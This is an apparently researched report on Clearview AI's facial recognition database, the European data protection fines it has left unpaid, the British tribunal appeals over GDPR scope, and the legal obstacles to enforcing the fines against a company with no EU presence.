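# Ioannis Kouvakas and Privacy International on Clearview AI's unpaid European fines

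## The European decisions against Clearview and its refusal to comply

Clearview AI is an American facial recognition company that Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in New York in 2017. It copies photographs of faces from the open internet without asking the people in them and sells access to the database, mainly to police forces and other government bodies. Between 2021 and 2024, regulators in six European countries found that this breaks European privacy law, and five of them fined the company. Clearview has paid none of the EU fines and appears to have kept Europeans' data.

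The French regulator, the CNIL, described the system in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). Clearview's software copies every image that contains a face, including children's faces, from social networks, company staff pages, blogs, news sites and online videos. It takes whatever a visitor can see without logging in. From each face it computes a template, a set of numbers specific to that face. To identify a stranger, a police officer uploads a picture, and the software computes its template and searches for close matches. The officer receives the matching photographs and the addresses of the pages they came from, which may lead to a name, an employer or a social media account. The CNIL counted more than 20 billion images in 2022. By October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian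 privacy group.

Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance, helped start the European cases. Ioannis Kouvakas is one of its lawyers. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, listed him as Senior Legal Officer and Assistant General Counsel.

### The law

The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The UK kept a near-identical version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to handle personal data, and stricter rules cover sensitive data, including biometric data that identify a person. Each country has a data protection authority that applies these rules, such as the CNIL in France, the Garante in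 Italy and the Information Commissioner (ICO) in the UK. The authority can issue a deletion order, which requires a company to erase personal data and usually to stop collecting it. It can also impose an administrative fine, which comes from a regulator rather than a criminal court.

A regulator can establish that a law applies to a company (scope) and still be unable to make the company obey or pay (enforcement). Article 3(2) extends the GDPR to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Such a company must normally appoint an Article 27 representative, a contact person or firm inside the EU. Clearview had still not done so in June 2026, according to Vlačihová's article *60 miliard tváří* on the Czech site Lupa.cz.

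The authorities relied on behavioural monitoring, though a face search engine doesn't obviously monitor anybody. The CNIL reasoned that, under the law's wording, the processing need only be "related to" monitoring. A search result gathers a person's photographs, the pages they appeared on and sometimes where they were taken, and from these a user can learn about the person's habits, tastes and movements. The CNIL called that a behavioural profile and added that a user who repeats the search later can see what has changed.

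The opposing view has some support. The CNIL itself quoted guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, under which not all online collection of personal data counts as monitoring. The ICO held instead that the police customer does the monitoring and that Clearview's processing relates to it. The law firm Linklaters, in its commentary *UK – Empty threats?*, doubted that this was a conventional reading. The question is still before the British courts. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported that an appeal reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026.

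### The complaints of May 2021

On 27 May 2021 four organisations filed complaints against Clearview in five countries. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists them as Privacy International in the UK and France, noyb in Austria, Homo Digitalis in Greece and the Hermes Centre for Transparency and Digital Human Rights in Italy. They based the complaints on individuals' requests to Clearview for their own data and on Privacy International's technical and legal analysis. By then the CNIL had been receiving complaints from individuals since May 2020 and had already sent Clearview a questionnaire.

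The complainants argued that the GDPR covers Clearview because it processes European residents' data on a mass scale, and that the company has no legal ground for doing so. It never asked for consent, and they said it could not rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. They also accused it of not telling people what it was doing with their data and of using pictures for a purpose far removed from the one people had posted them for. They argued that police use of the tool did not meet the separate EU rules on law enforcement data.

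Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone may reuse a public photograph. The GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the complainants argued that posting a picture does not make a face template public in this sense. The CNIL reasoned similarly about legitimate interests, finding that people who post a photo can expect strangers to look at it occasionally, but not to feed it into facial recognition software. Clearview's lawyers had argued the opposite before an American court, claiming in *Clearview Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2020) that a person who makes photos public waives any right to privacy in them.

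### Six decisions

A company with an EU headquarters deals mainly with one lead authority. Clearview has no EU establishment, so each national authority acted alone and for its own territory.

The French case was typical. The CNIL's chair ordered Clearview on 26 November 2021 to comply within two months, and her office sent two reminders the following spring. Clearview did not reply or attend the hearing on 13 October 2022, and four days later the CNIL fined it €20 million. This was almost certainly the maximum. The GDPR caps fines for such breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The turnover limit would exceed €20 million only if Clearview's turnover were above €500 million, and press reports had valued the whole company at €130 million in early 2021.

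According to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), the Austrian authority found several infringements, ordered Clearview to erase the data of the one man who had complained, and told it to appoint a representative in the EU. It imposed no fine and no general ban. Reports misdescribe this decision more often than the others. Solomon, for example, names Austria among the countries that together "imposed roughly €100 million in penalties".

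The Dutch authority, which had not been part of the 2021 campaign, opened its own investigation and also received complaints. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* records a total fine of €30.5 million and four orders to end ongoing violations. Accounts date the fine differently because, as Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros* explains, the authority decided on it in May 2024 and announced it in September.

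The law firm DAC Beachcroft wrote that Clearview had challenged the Italian decision on jurisdictional grounds, whereas noyb says the company challenged none of the EU decisions. Both accounts can be right if Clearview never took its objection to court.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Order | Clearview's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 26 November 2021 (order); 17 October 2022 (fine); 13 April 2023 (late penalty) | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal ground; delete the data held | No reply to the order; absent from the hearing | CNIL; Privacy International |
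| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collection and processing in Italy; delete the data | Objected to Italian jurisdiction | Privacy International; DAC Beachcroft; Solomon |
| UK | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop processing UK residents' data; delete it | Appealed; case still in the courts in October 2026 | Privacy International; Rijo |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece; delete it | None at any stage | Privacy International; Solomon |
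| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Erase one complainant's data; appoint a representative | No representative by June 2026 | EDPB; Vlačihová |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end continuing violations, backed by further penalties | No formal objection | EDPB; Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* |

### What the fines add up to

France's CNIL had backed its deletion order with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, the most that French law allows, starting two months after it notified the company. Clearview sent no proof of compliance in that time, and on 13 April 2023 the CNIL imposed a penalty of €5.2 million, as the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) records. That sum equals 52 days of delay at the daily rate. At most 117 days had built up by then, because the two months cannot have ended before 17 December 2022. Privacy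 International's chronology shows no further French penalty, although a full year at the same rate would have come to €36.5 million.

The EU total is then 20 + 20 + 20 + 5.2 + 30.5, or €95.7 million. Noyb and Solomon both say "roughly" €100 million. They may simply be rounding, or they may be including the further penalties of up to €5.1 million that the Dutch authority threatened if Clearview ignored its orders. Adding the maximum penalty gives €100.8 million, but neither noyb nor Solomon mentions the authority ever charging it. Vlačihová's total of €107 million is higher partly because her list includes the British fine, worth some €9 million, but adding that fine to the EU total gives only about €105 million.

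### Payment and deletion

It is well established that Clearview has not paid. A CNIL spokesperson confirmed in May 2023 that it had paid none of the French penalties, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (2023). In April 2025 Solomon and IrpiMedia found that the company had paid nothing to any EU authority. A spokesperson for the Greek authority told Solomon in writing that it could not start collecting because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe, and that the other authorities had the same problem. The Greek state had not even managed to formally deliver the decision to the company. The evidence of non-payment is firmest for April 2025 because it comes directly from officials. Noyb reported the same situation in October 2025, when it filed a criminal complaint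 asking Austrian prosecutors to investigate, and Vlačihová still described the fines as unenforced in June 2026.

The evidence on deletion is less direct. Solomon says only that the company has not, "it appears", deleted European data. The Dutch authority found the violations continuing in May 2024, and Clearview did not answer when Solomon asked what it held on one of Solomon's EU-based reporters. By Clearview's own count, its database has roughly tripled since 2022. None of this proves that a particular European's face is still in the database, and Clearview did tell the Hamburg authority, in a separate case, that it had deleted certain data. But Clearview sent nothing to the CNIL, even though it could have stopped a charge of €100,000 a day by reporting that it had erased the faces of several million people in France, if it had done so.

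### Clearview's defence and the Illinois filters

Clearview has never accepted that the GDPR applies to it. When the Dutch fine became public in September 2024, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the regulation. He also called the decision "unenforceable" in a statement to the Associated Press, carried in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024). Article 3(2) covers companies that monitor people in the EU even if they have no office or customers there, so the lack of customers would answer a charge of selling to Europeans but not the charge of monitoring them.

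Clearview's other defence is that it cannot comply in practice. Ton-That said while he was chief executive that "there is no way to determine if a person has French citizenship" from a public photo, and so Clearview could not delete French residents' data. The CNIL's order covers people located in France, regardless of citizenship. But a face doesn't reveal where someone lives either, and Linklaters agreed that literal compliance with the similar British order was technically impossible.

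What Clearview did in Illinois makes the defence look a good deal weaker. In 2020 it faced a class action under that state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and its lawyers told the court in May of that year about a set of filters:

- Clearview had blocked photos with an Illinois geolocation from appearing in searches.
- It would compute no face templates from images whose metadata pointed to Illinois.
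- It would likewise skip images on servers with Illinois IP addresses, and websites with words such as "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses.

The lawyers said the company had done this voluntarily, and in the same document they denied that the Illinois statute applied or that the court had jurisdiction over the company. The judge listed several of these changes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2021), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* reports that in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to keep trying to filter out Illinois photographs for five more years.

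These filters rely on rough signs of location, not on a record of who lives in Illinois. A French version could use French IP addresses, French place names in web addresses and location data inside image files. It would miss many photos, such as a Parisian's holiday picture posted on an American social network with no location attached. It would also fall short of the CNIL's order, because blocking a photo from search results doesn't delete it. Linklaters reports, however, that the ICO was prepared to accept comparable steps for UK residents as "practical compliance". The Commissioner, John Edwards, said he had offered to waive the fine if Clearview deleted the data and stayed out of the British market, but Clearview declined.

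Clearview's objection may now be more about cost than feasibility. In 2020 its lawyers told the Illinois court that any steps beyond the filters "would effectively put Clearview out of business". In the British appeal six years later, the company argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

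## Kouvakas and Privacy International on law without enforcement

### What Kouvakas has said

Kouvakas has said little about Clearview under his own name, only a few sentences in 2021 and a few more in 2025. Fortune (2021) published the first of these when the complaints were filed that May. He said that extracting people's facial features and sharing them with the police and other companies "goes far beyond what we could ...". Clearview replied that the data requests behind the complaints concerned only publicly available information.

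When the ICO announced on 29 November 2021 that it provisionally intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million, he said, "It is finally time for companies like Clearview AI to face the music". The quotation appears in Privacy International's *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine against facial recognition company* (2021), which lists him as acting general counsel. The final fine, six months later, was less than half that sum.

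About a week after the announcement, Privacy International followed up with an unsigned article, *The ICO's announcement about Clearview AI* (2021). In it, the organisation told policymakers that they didn't need new laws against harmful AI, because the existing ones could be enough "if properly enforced by independent regulators that are not afraid to issue meaningful fines".

By April 2025 the regulators had issued their fines but collected none of the EU ones. Kouvakas told Solomon that the GDPR is one of the strictest data protection laws and a model for others, but that "it means nothing if it cannot be properly enforced". He was asking for some way to make a company pay, which is a different kind of enforcement from what Privacy International had sought in 2021, when it wanted regulators brave enough to impose large fines.

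He made the same point about two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. Both, he said, would be "of little real use" if nobody could enforce them against companies that break them. The comparison fits the Digital Services Act better, since a small foreign website could ignore it much as Clearview ignores the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act covers only a few very large companies that do a lot of business in Europe, and experts told Solomon that the EU has managed to hold companies like Google, Amazon and Meta to account.

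Kouvakas doesn't appear to have commented publicly since. When Privacy International won an important ruling in Britain in October 2025, the only one of its staff it quoted in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* was Tom West, its programme director.

### Whether an unpaid fine does anything

What Kouvakas gave Solomon was a conclusion. The argument behind it, pieced together from Privacy International's texts and the history of the fines, runs roughly as follows:

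1. The GDPR applies to Clearview, because the company's business involves monitoring people in Europe.
2. Data protection authorities have ruled that Clearview breaks the law and have ordered it to delete data and pay fines.
3. Clearview ignores these rulings, and no authority has been able to make it obey.
4. So the rights that the GDPR gives to the people in Clearview's database have no practical effect.

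Clearview disputes step 1. Step 3 is true of the EU but not quite true of the UK, where Clearview has appealed. Step 4 is the most doubtful, because a fine might do some good even if the company never pays it.

The Greek authority seems to have counted on that. Two sources told Solomon that it considered a formal reprimand but chose the maximum fine to signal how seriously it took the violations. "We don't expect to get the payment," said one official, who called this "the strategy of name and shame". On this view, the fine is meant to publicize the finding that Clearview broke the law, and it succeeds once people hear about it, whether or not Clearview pays.

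Shame works best on companies that need Europeans' good opinion. Clearview sells mainly to police and security agencies outside Europe, and Solomon names US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among its top clients, so a Greek fine seems unlikely to bother it. The fine could still deter a company with an office in Athens by showing that scraping faces can cost €20 million, but it also shows companies with no presence in Europe that they may pay nothing. Privacy experts told Solomon that PimEyes, a face search engine believed to be registered in Belize, also claims to be out of reach. The Greek official acknowledged the strategy's limits, saying "We can't guarantee it won't happen again".

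A stronger reply to Kouvakas is that the decisions help keep Clearview out of the European market. The company says it has no customers in the EU, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using the service. Those organisations are based in the Netherlands and have money there, so they have reason to take the warning seriously.

How much the fines contributed is less clear, at least in Britain. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a small number of British clients tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. The trial ended about two months after a New York Times report first brought Clearview worldwide attention, and more than two years before the ICO's fine. Publicity looks like a better explanation for the end of the trial than the fine, although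 the fine may have helped keep the company from returning.

A complete withdrawal from Europe would protect people there from searches by their own police, but someone in Lyon whose photos are in the database could still turn up in a search by an American police force. The French deletion order was meant to prevent that. So "means nothing" is too strong for the fines as a whole, but about right for someone who wants their face removed from the database.

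### The British fine and the 2023 ruling

Britain is the one European country where Clearview has fought the regulator in court. The ICO's fine and its order to stop processing UK residents' data and delete it are dated 18 May 2022. Clearview appealed on 29 June to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. The tribunal first considered whether the ICO had the power to issue the fine and the order. It heard three days of argument in November 2022 and ruled on 17 October 2023, apologising for the delay.

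Most of the argument had been about Article 3(2), and Clearview lost on that point. The panel reasoned, in a passage the Upper Tribunal later quoted at length, that a description of behaviour includes a verb. Behaviour therefore covers where a person is, what they are doing and whom they associate with, but not their height or hair colour. The panel held that Clearview's customers monitor people when they use search results to find out such things and decide what to do about the person. It did not think that Clearview itself monitored anybody, because computing and sorting face templates is "an automated, mathematical exercise". But Article 3(2) still covered the company because its database was so closely connected with the customers' monitoring.

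Clearview won on a different provision. Article 2(2)(a) excludes processing that forms part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law". Nobody in the case thought the GDPR could regulate a foreign government. The panel accepted Clearview's evidence that all its customers at the time did criminal law enforcement or national security work outside the UK and the EU, and it concluded that Clearview's own processing was outside the GDPR's scope, as theirs was. The ICO therefore had no jurisdiction, and the panel overturned the fine.

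### The Upper Tribunal's reversal

The ICO appealed. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. Privacy International got permission to intervene, with up to 25 pages of written argument and half an hour to speak. Three judges heard the case in June 2025, and on 6 October they set aside the earlier ruling, accepting three of the ICO's four grounds. They rejected the ground concerning the British trial of 2019 and 2020. The ICO had not pressed that ground properly before the first tribunal.

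Clearview's argument about its police customers rested on comity, the principle that states respect one another's sovereignty. Its barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that the company was neither a state body nor the agent of one, but argued that when a police officer uploads a photo, Clearview's processing and the officer's become "effectively merged", so that regulating the company means regulating a foreign police force by the "back door". The argument has some merit, because if Clearview had to delete millions of British faces, a British order would shrink the database its American customers search.

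The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded. It reasoned that the officer uploads a picture and Clearview searches for it, each acting separately, as parties do in any exchange of electronic data. The judges knew of no authority that gives immunity to a private company selling a service to a state on ordinary commercial terms. They also read the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) far more narrowly, preferring Privacy International's interpretation to the ICO's. On that interpretation, the exclusion covers only matters that EU member states have kept under their own control, such as national security, and doesn't deal with foreign states at all.

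The judges also went further than the first panel on monitoring. Proops had argued that monitoring requires some kind of watching. The ICO's counsel gave the example of a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody plays the recording, because it makes the recording so that someone can look if they need to. They held that Clearview does much the same when it collects photographs and arranges them by face.

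The evidence included about 90 pages of Clearview's material on one man. It showed him with a child, smoking, performing music and carrying a handgun, and it included police mugshots. Clearview had all of this sorted and ready whether or not any customer searched for him.

The judges added that Article 3(2) would cover Clearview even if only its customers did the monitoring, because the processing need only be "related to" monitoring. Proops conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" if the point depended on the ordinary meaning of those words.

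### The Court of Appeal

Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, as an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. By Rijo's account there are three grounds:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers;
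- whether the processing escapes the UK GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states.

Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people. If the court finds that it doesn't, Clearview must still win on one of the other two points. The question about foreign states arises only if the court also decides that Clearview's processing relates to what its customers do.

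Privacy International supported the ICO on the two monitoring grounds and concentrated on the third. In an 18-page written argument, it says that only governments can claim the immunity that international law gives them, and that Clearview doesn't seek such immunity for its own activities. Rijo notes that this account of Clearview's case comes from an opponent, as he did not have Clearview's own written argument. Burt reports that Clearview denied that its technology monitors behaviour.

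Clearview's best support on that point may come from the Court of Appeal itself. In *Soriano*, an earlier case about articles published online, Lord Justice Warby said that merely collecting data about someone's behaviour "might not" amount to monitoring. The Upper Tribunal admitted that he seemed to think it unlikely that collection alone would qualify. It answered that Clearview does much more than collect pictures, because it also analyses, sorts and stores them for customers to search. The closest question in the appeal is probably whether automated sorting is enough of a difference.

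The appeal's result may also interest regulators outside Britain. Crane (2026) notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that the appeal concerns the EU GDPR as well as the British version, although a British court's reading does not bind courts in the EU. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

### What a win on scope would leave undone

If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided whether Clearview broke the law or whether the penalty was proportionate. Clearview's appeal against the fine is still open, although Biometric Update described the 2025 ruling as reinstating the fine, which is true in a sense. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 the ICO can't recover a penalty until such appeals are over, so the British fine, unlike the French one, isn't overdue. Clearview could seek to appeal again after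 the First-tier Tribunal's next ruling. Even a final penalty would be against a Delaware company that had no corporate presence in the UK when the ICO fined it.

The EU authorities are already in roughly that position. If noyb is right, Clearview challenged none of their decisions in court, so the finding that the GDPR applies still stands there. But the authorities have not collected any money. As early as 2022, Biometric Update reported that a researcher named Jasserand was asking how anyone could compel Clearview to comply with decisions from countries where it has no presence.

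Clearview's lawyers argued that if Britain can't enforce a rule against a company overseas, a court should hesitate to read the rule as covering that company. They cited a principle of British law under which courts presume that Parliament doesn't mean to bind foreigners abroad, partly because the attempt would usually be "futile in practice". Kouvakas recognizes the same problem but concludes that a law covering such companies needs a means of enforcement.

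The Upper Tribunal rejected Clearview's inference because the GDPR expressly extends to companies abroad, so the presumption does not apply. That settles what the legislators meant, but it has no bearing on whether the ICO could ever collect the fine.

A loss for the ICO would have more immediate consequences than a win. It would leave the British fine without a legal basis and give Clearview a senior court's ruling to cite against the EU authorities, which have relied on the same words in Article 3(2).

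### Privacy International on exemptions and cooperation

Privacy International gave its fullest response to the 2025 ruling in *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, an unsigned and undated essay. The essay mentions the criminal complaint that noyb filed in October 2025 and says Clearview was still seeking to appeal, so it probably appeared before the company received permission to do so on 19 December. It suggests that Clearview prefers to fight over jurisdiction because it "lost in Illinois" when it fought over substance. The Illinois case ended in a settlement, so "lost" is imprecise, though the settlement did impose real restrictions.

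Its main concern is exemptions for police and security services. The GDPR excludes some state activities because other rules cover them, chiefly the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police work. That directive doesn't govern a private supplier like Clearview. If the supplier could claim its customer's exemption, and the customer could avoid oversight by relying on the supplier, neither would be accountable for the data.

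The ICO had illustrated this problem to the Upper Tribunal with the example of a British police force using Clearview. The rules on law enforcement data would bind the police, but on Clearview's reading no data protection law would bind Clearview. The judges agreed that the results could be "surprising" but did not need to decide whether they were absurd. Privacy International concludes that courts should read security exemptions narrowly.

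Privacy International sees a similar risk in the EU's AI Act, which prohibits building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the web. This is more or less what Clearview does. But the act has exemptions for national security and immigration. Privacy International warns that banning an activity for commercial purposes may not remove a company's incentive to pursue it while governments offer attractive contracts.

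The essay doesn't discuss another possible weakness in the ban. The AI Act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results someone uses there, and it has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule on behavioural monitoring. A company that sells only to police forces outside the EU might therefore escape the ban.

Privacy International writes only briefly about enforcement in its essay, and more mildly than Kouvakas. It says that recognising that the law covers multinational companies "may not mean enough if enforcement falls flat", and that "better international co-operation may be needed". It doesn't say which governments should agree to what, which is an awkward question for a civil liberties group. In the same essay, it acknowledges that governments often regulate technology companies badly, citing the British government's use of secret orders to make Apple undermine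 encryption. A general agreement to enforce one another's orders against technology companies could help governments collect the Clearview fines, but it could also help a government enforce an order like the one against Apple. Privacy International could only support an agreement that let courts refuse orders of that kind.

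## Where enforcement stops when a company has no EU presence

The Greek data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million on 13 July 2022. To collect the money, Greece has to reach the company, formally serve it with the decision and find assets to seize in Greece or the United States, but it hasn't managed to do any of these.

### Contact

Clearview never appointed an Article 27 representative, which Solomon describes as both a violation in itself and a key obstacle to enforcement.

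A representative would have made it easier to deliver the decision but not to collect the money. The GDPR gives representatives a few duties of their own, chiefly keeping a record of the company's data processing and giving regulators information on request. A regulator can hold a representative liable for neglecting those duties, but not for the company's unlawful processing or its fines.

In the first version of its guidelines on the GDPR's territorial reach, the EDPB wrote that authorities could start enforcement "against" a company's representative. The law firm Adams and Reese says uncertainty about whether representatives were liable kept most companies from offering to act as one. The EDPB then changed "against" to "through", which means that a regulator can send an order or a fine to the representative but must still collect the money from the company. Making representatives liable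 would give regulators someone within reach to collect from, but few firms would agree to represent Clearview if they might have to pay €20 million on its behalf.

Regulators can fine a company for not having a representative, but they then have to collect the fine. The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a US-based website that publishes people's contact details, €525,000 for this reason and then needed to know how to collect the money. At its request, the EDPB commissioned an outside expert, Helena Kastlová. Kastlová (2024) concluded in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* that American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce such a fine.

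### Service

Because Clearview had no representative in Europe, the Greek authority had to serve its decision in the United States. It did so through the Greek foreign ministry and the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. An internal consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine, records that service "was not possible" because "no representative showed up to receive it". The wording suggests that the consulate had invited Clearview to collect the decision.

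Italy also tried through its New York consulate and got no reply. In 2024 the Garante asked the Italian state's lawyers for advice, and they recommended hiring an American law firm. Solomon reported in April 2025 that the matter was still unresolved.

The consulates could do little to make Clearview comply. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. So Greece can apply its law to a company in New York, but Greek officials can't go there to enforce it.

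Clearview surely knew about the European fines, since its chief legal officer publicly dismissed the Dutch one. But formal service still matters, because an American court asked to recognise a foreign decision may refuse if the defendant had no proper notice. The decision must also be final in its home country, and in many legal systems the time to appeal starts only when the decision is served.

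Once a regulator has served its decision, the company gains less by ignoring it. Kastlová cites a 1962 New York case, *Regierungspraesident Land Nordrhein Westfalen v. Rosenthal*, in which a German administrative body had revoked a payment to a former German national and demanded the money back. He had received a copy of the decision but did not use his right to challenge it in court. The New York court enforced the decision, holding that his failure to appeal had made it binding. The case concerned a repayment rather than a fine, so it would not make the Greek penalty enforceable, but it shows why Clearview might prefer that no consulate ever serves it with a decision.

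Clearview also has a legal reason not to answer regulators at all. A company that takes part in foreign proceedings without objecting to the court's jurisdiction may lose the right to object later in the United States. Clearview could have objected from the start, as it did in Britain, but by staying away it avoided the cost of a defence and kept the right to object.

### Collection in Greece

Greece's tax authority, the Independent Authority for Public Revenue, would normally collect the fine. It could do so if Clearview had a bank account or an office in Greece, or if a Greek customer owed the company money. Clearview has none of these in Greece or anywhere else in the EU.

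The process seems to have stopped before the tax authority looked for assets, because the data protection authority could not register the fine for collection. The tax authority told Solomon that such fines are hard to collect from companies with no business in Greece or the EU unless the countries involved have agreed to enforce each other's administrative penalties. Greece has no such agreement with the United States.

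A company with offices in the EU can't avoid a fine this way, though it can delay payment for years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the big American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. An Irish court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the commission's fines at about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million, or less than half of one percent, had been paid.

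The newspaper published those figures in September 2026, just after the commission fined Google €403 million for its handling of users' location data. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reported that the investigation began in 2020. Google may therefore not pay until many years after the conduct that led to the fine.

Ireland has collected a barely larger share of its fines than Greece has, so the claim that Europe has held the largest companies to account seems somewhat overstated, at least financially. But Google has property and a large business in Ireland, so the state could seize assets if the courts confirm the fine. Greece would have nothing to seize from Clearview even if every court in the country confirmed its fine.

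### Collection in the United States

Clearview's assets are presumably in the United States, so Greece's remaining option is to ask an American court for help. Clearview is incorporated in Delaware, and a business can be sued for almost anything in the state where it is incorporated, so a court there would have power over the company. Greece would still have difficulty because its claim is for a fine.

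No general federal law governs the recognition of foreign judgments, so each state has its own rules, though most are similar. Kastlová lists 29 states, including Delaware and New York, that have adopted a 2005 model law, the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act. Section 3(b) excludes judgments for taxes and any judgment that is "a fine or other penalty". The *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, has the same rule in section 489. American courts "do not recognize or enforce" foreign judgments for fines unless a statute or an international agreement authorises it. The previous edition, from 1987, said only that courts "are not required to" do so.

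These rules concern court judgments, whereas a data protection authority is part of the executive. Kastlová thinks American courts would probably treat the authority's decisions the same way as judgments. Greece would therefore gain little by first getting a Greek court to confirm the fine, because it would still be a fine.

The usual justification is that one country's courts should not enforce another country's public law. If American judges collected foreign fines, they would be serving a foreign government's interests and would have to decide which governments' policies deserved their help. The rule that protects Clearview would also protect an American newspaper that a foreign government had fined for criticising it. English courts also refuse to enforce foreign penalties, according to *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, the leading English textbook on the subject.

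The closest American precedent is *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2006. French anti-racism groups had sued Yahoo in France because its auction site listed Nazi memorabilia. A French court ordered the company to block French users from the listings and threatened a penalty for each day of delay, much as the CNIL later did with Clearview. Yahoo then asked the American courts to declare the French orders unenforceable.

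The appeals court said that it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce such a penalty, partly because the money would go to the government instead of compensating the groups that had sued. The French court had never imposed the penalty, so the appeals court was predicting the outcome, not refusing to collect. Still, it is a senior court, and it based its prediction on a rule that the US Supreme Court had discussed as early as 1892, in *Huntington v. Attrill*.

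One possible way around the rule is that the 2005 model law leaves courts free to recognise other judgments out of comity. Kastlová found no case in which an American court had used this freedom to enforce a foreign penalty. The closest was a 2001 Arizona decision, *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman*, which recognised a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000. That sum covered the cost of investigating a securities fraud and included no penalty. A European authority could perhaps try to recover its investigation costs from Clearview in the same way, but those costs would probably be far smaller than the fine.

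The deletion orders don't ask for money. American courts sometimes recognise foreign orders of this kind, but they apply much the same tests as they do to money judgments and choose the remedy themselves. An order to delete the faces of everyone in Greece protects the public at large, which could lead a court to treat it as a penalty. Clearview could also argue that the order violated its right to free speech. The Austrian decision may be the easiest to defend in an American court, because it concerns only one man's data and carries no fine.

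### Damages instead of fines

American courts are much more willing to enforce a foreign judgment that compensates someone for an injury. In *Huntington*, the Supreme Court distinguished between punishing "an offence against the public justice of the State" and giving a private remedy to an injured person. The purpose of the award determines whether it can be enforced, regardless of who receives the money, so a foreign government can recover a debt but a private person can't enforce an award of punitive damages.

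The GDPR allows people to claim compensation, and EAPIL's *The Private International Law Dimension of the GDPR* (2026) explains that they can sue in the EU country where they live. Someone in Athens could therefore sue Clearview there, win damages and ask a court in New York or Delaware to enforce the judgment. The American law firm Wyrick considers this possible, and Kastlová suggests that regulators who can't collect a fine direct complainants to this option.

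Clearview would probably reply that the Greek court had no jurisdiction over it. American courts ask whether a defendant had enough contact with the place where it was sued to make the case fair. Kastlová considers it "highly questionable" that copying and compiling Europeans' data from the internet, as in the Locatefamily case, would be enough. Clearview does roughly that, and says it has no European customers. The US Supreme Court has left open how its test applies to internet business, so it is uncertain whether Clearview's objection would succeed.

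The cost would put most people off in any case. A claimant would need to prove personal harm in a Greek court and then pay for a second case in the United States, probably to recover a modest sum. A group action could spread the cost, but the claimants would still have to overcome the objection about jurisdiction.

### What American claimants have obtained

Clearview could not ignore the Americans who sued it under biometric privacy law, because an American judgment would have been far harder to escape than a Greek one. The US Constitution requires each state to recognise judgments from other states' courts, but not from foreign courts. Clearview denied jurisdiction in Illinois, as it did in Europe, but in Illinois it went to court to argue the point.

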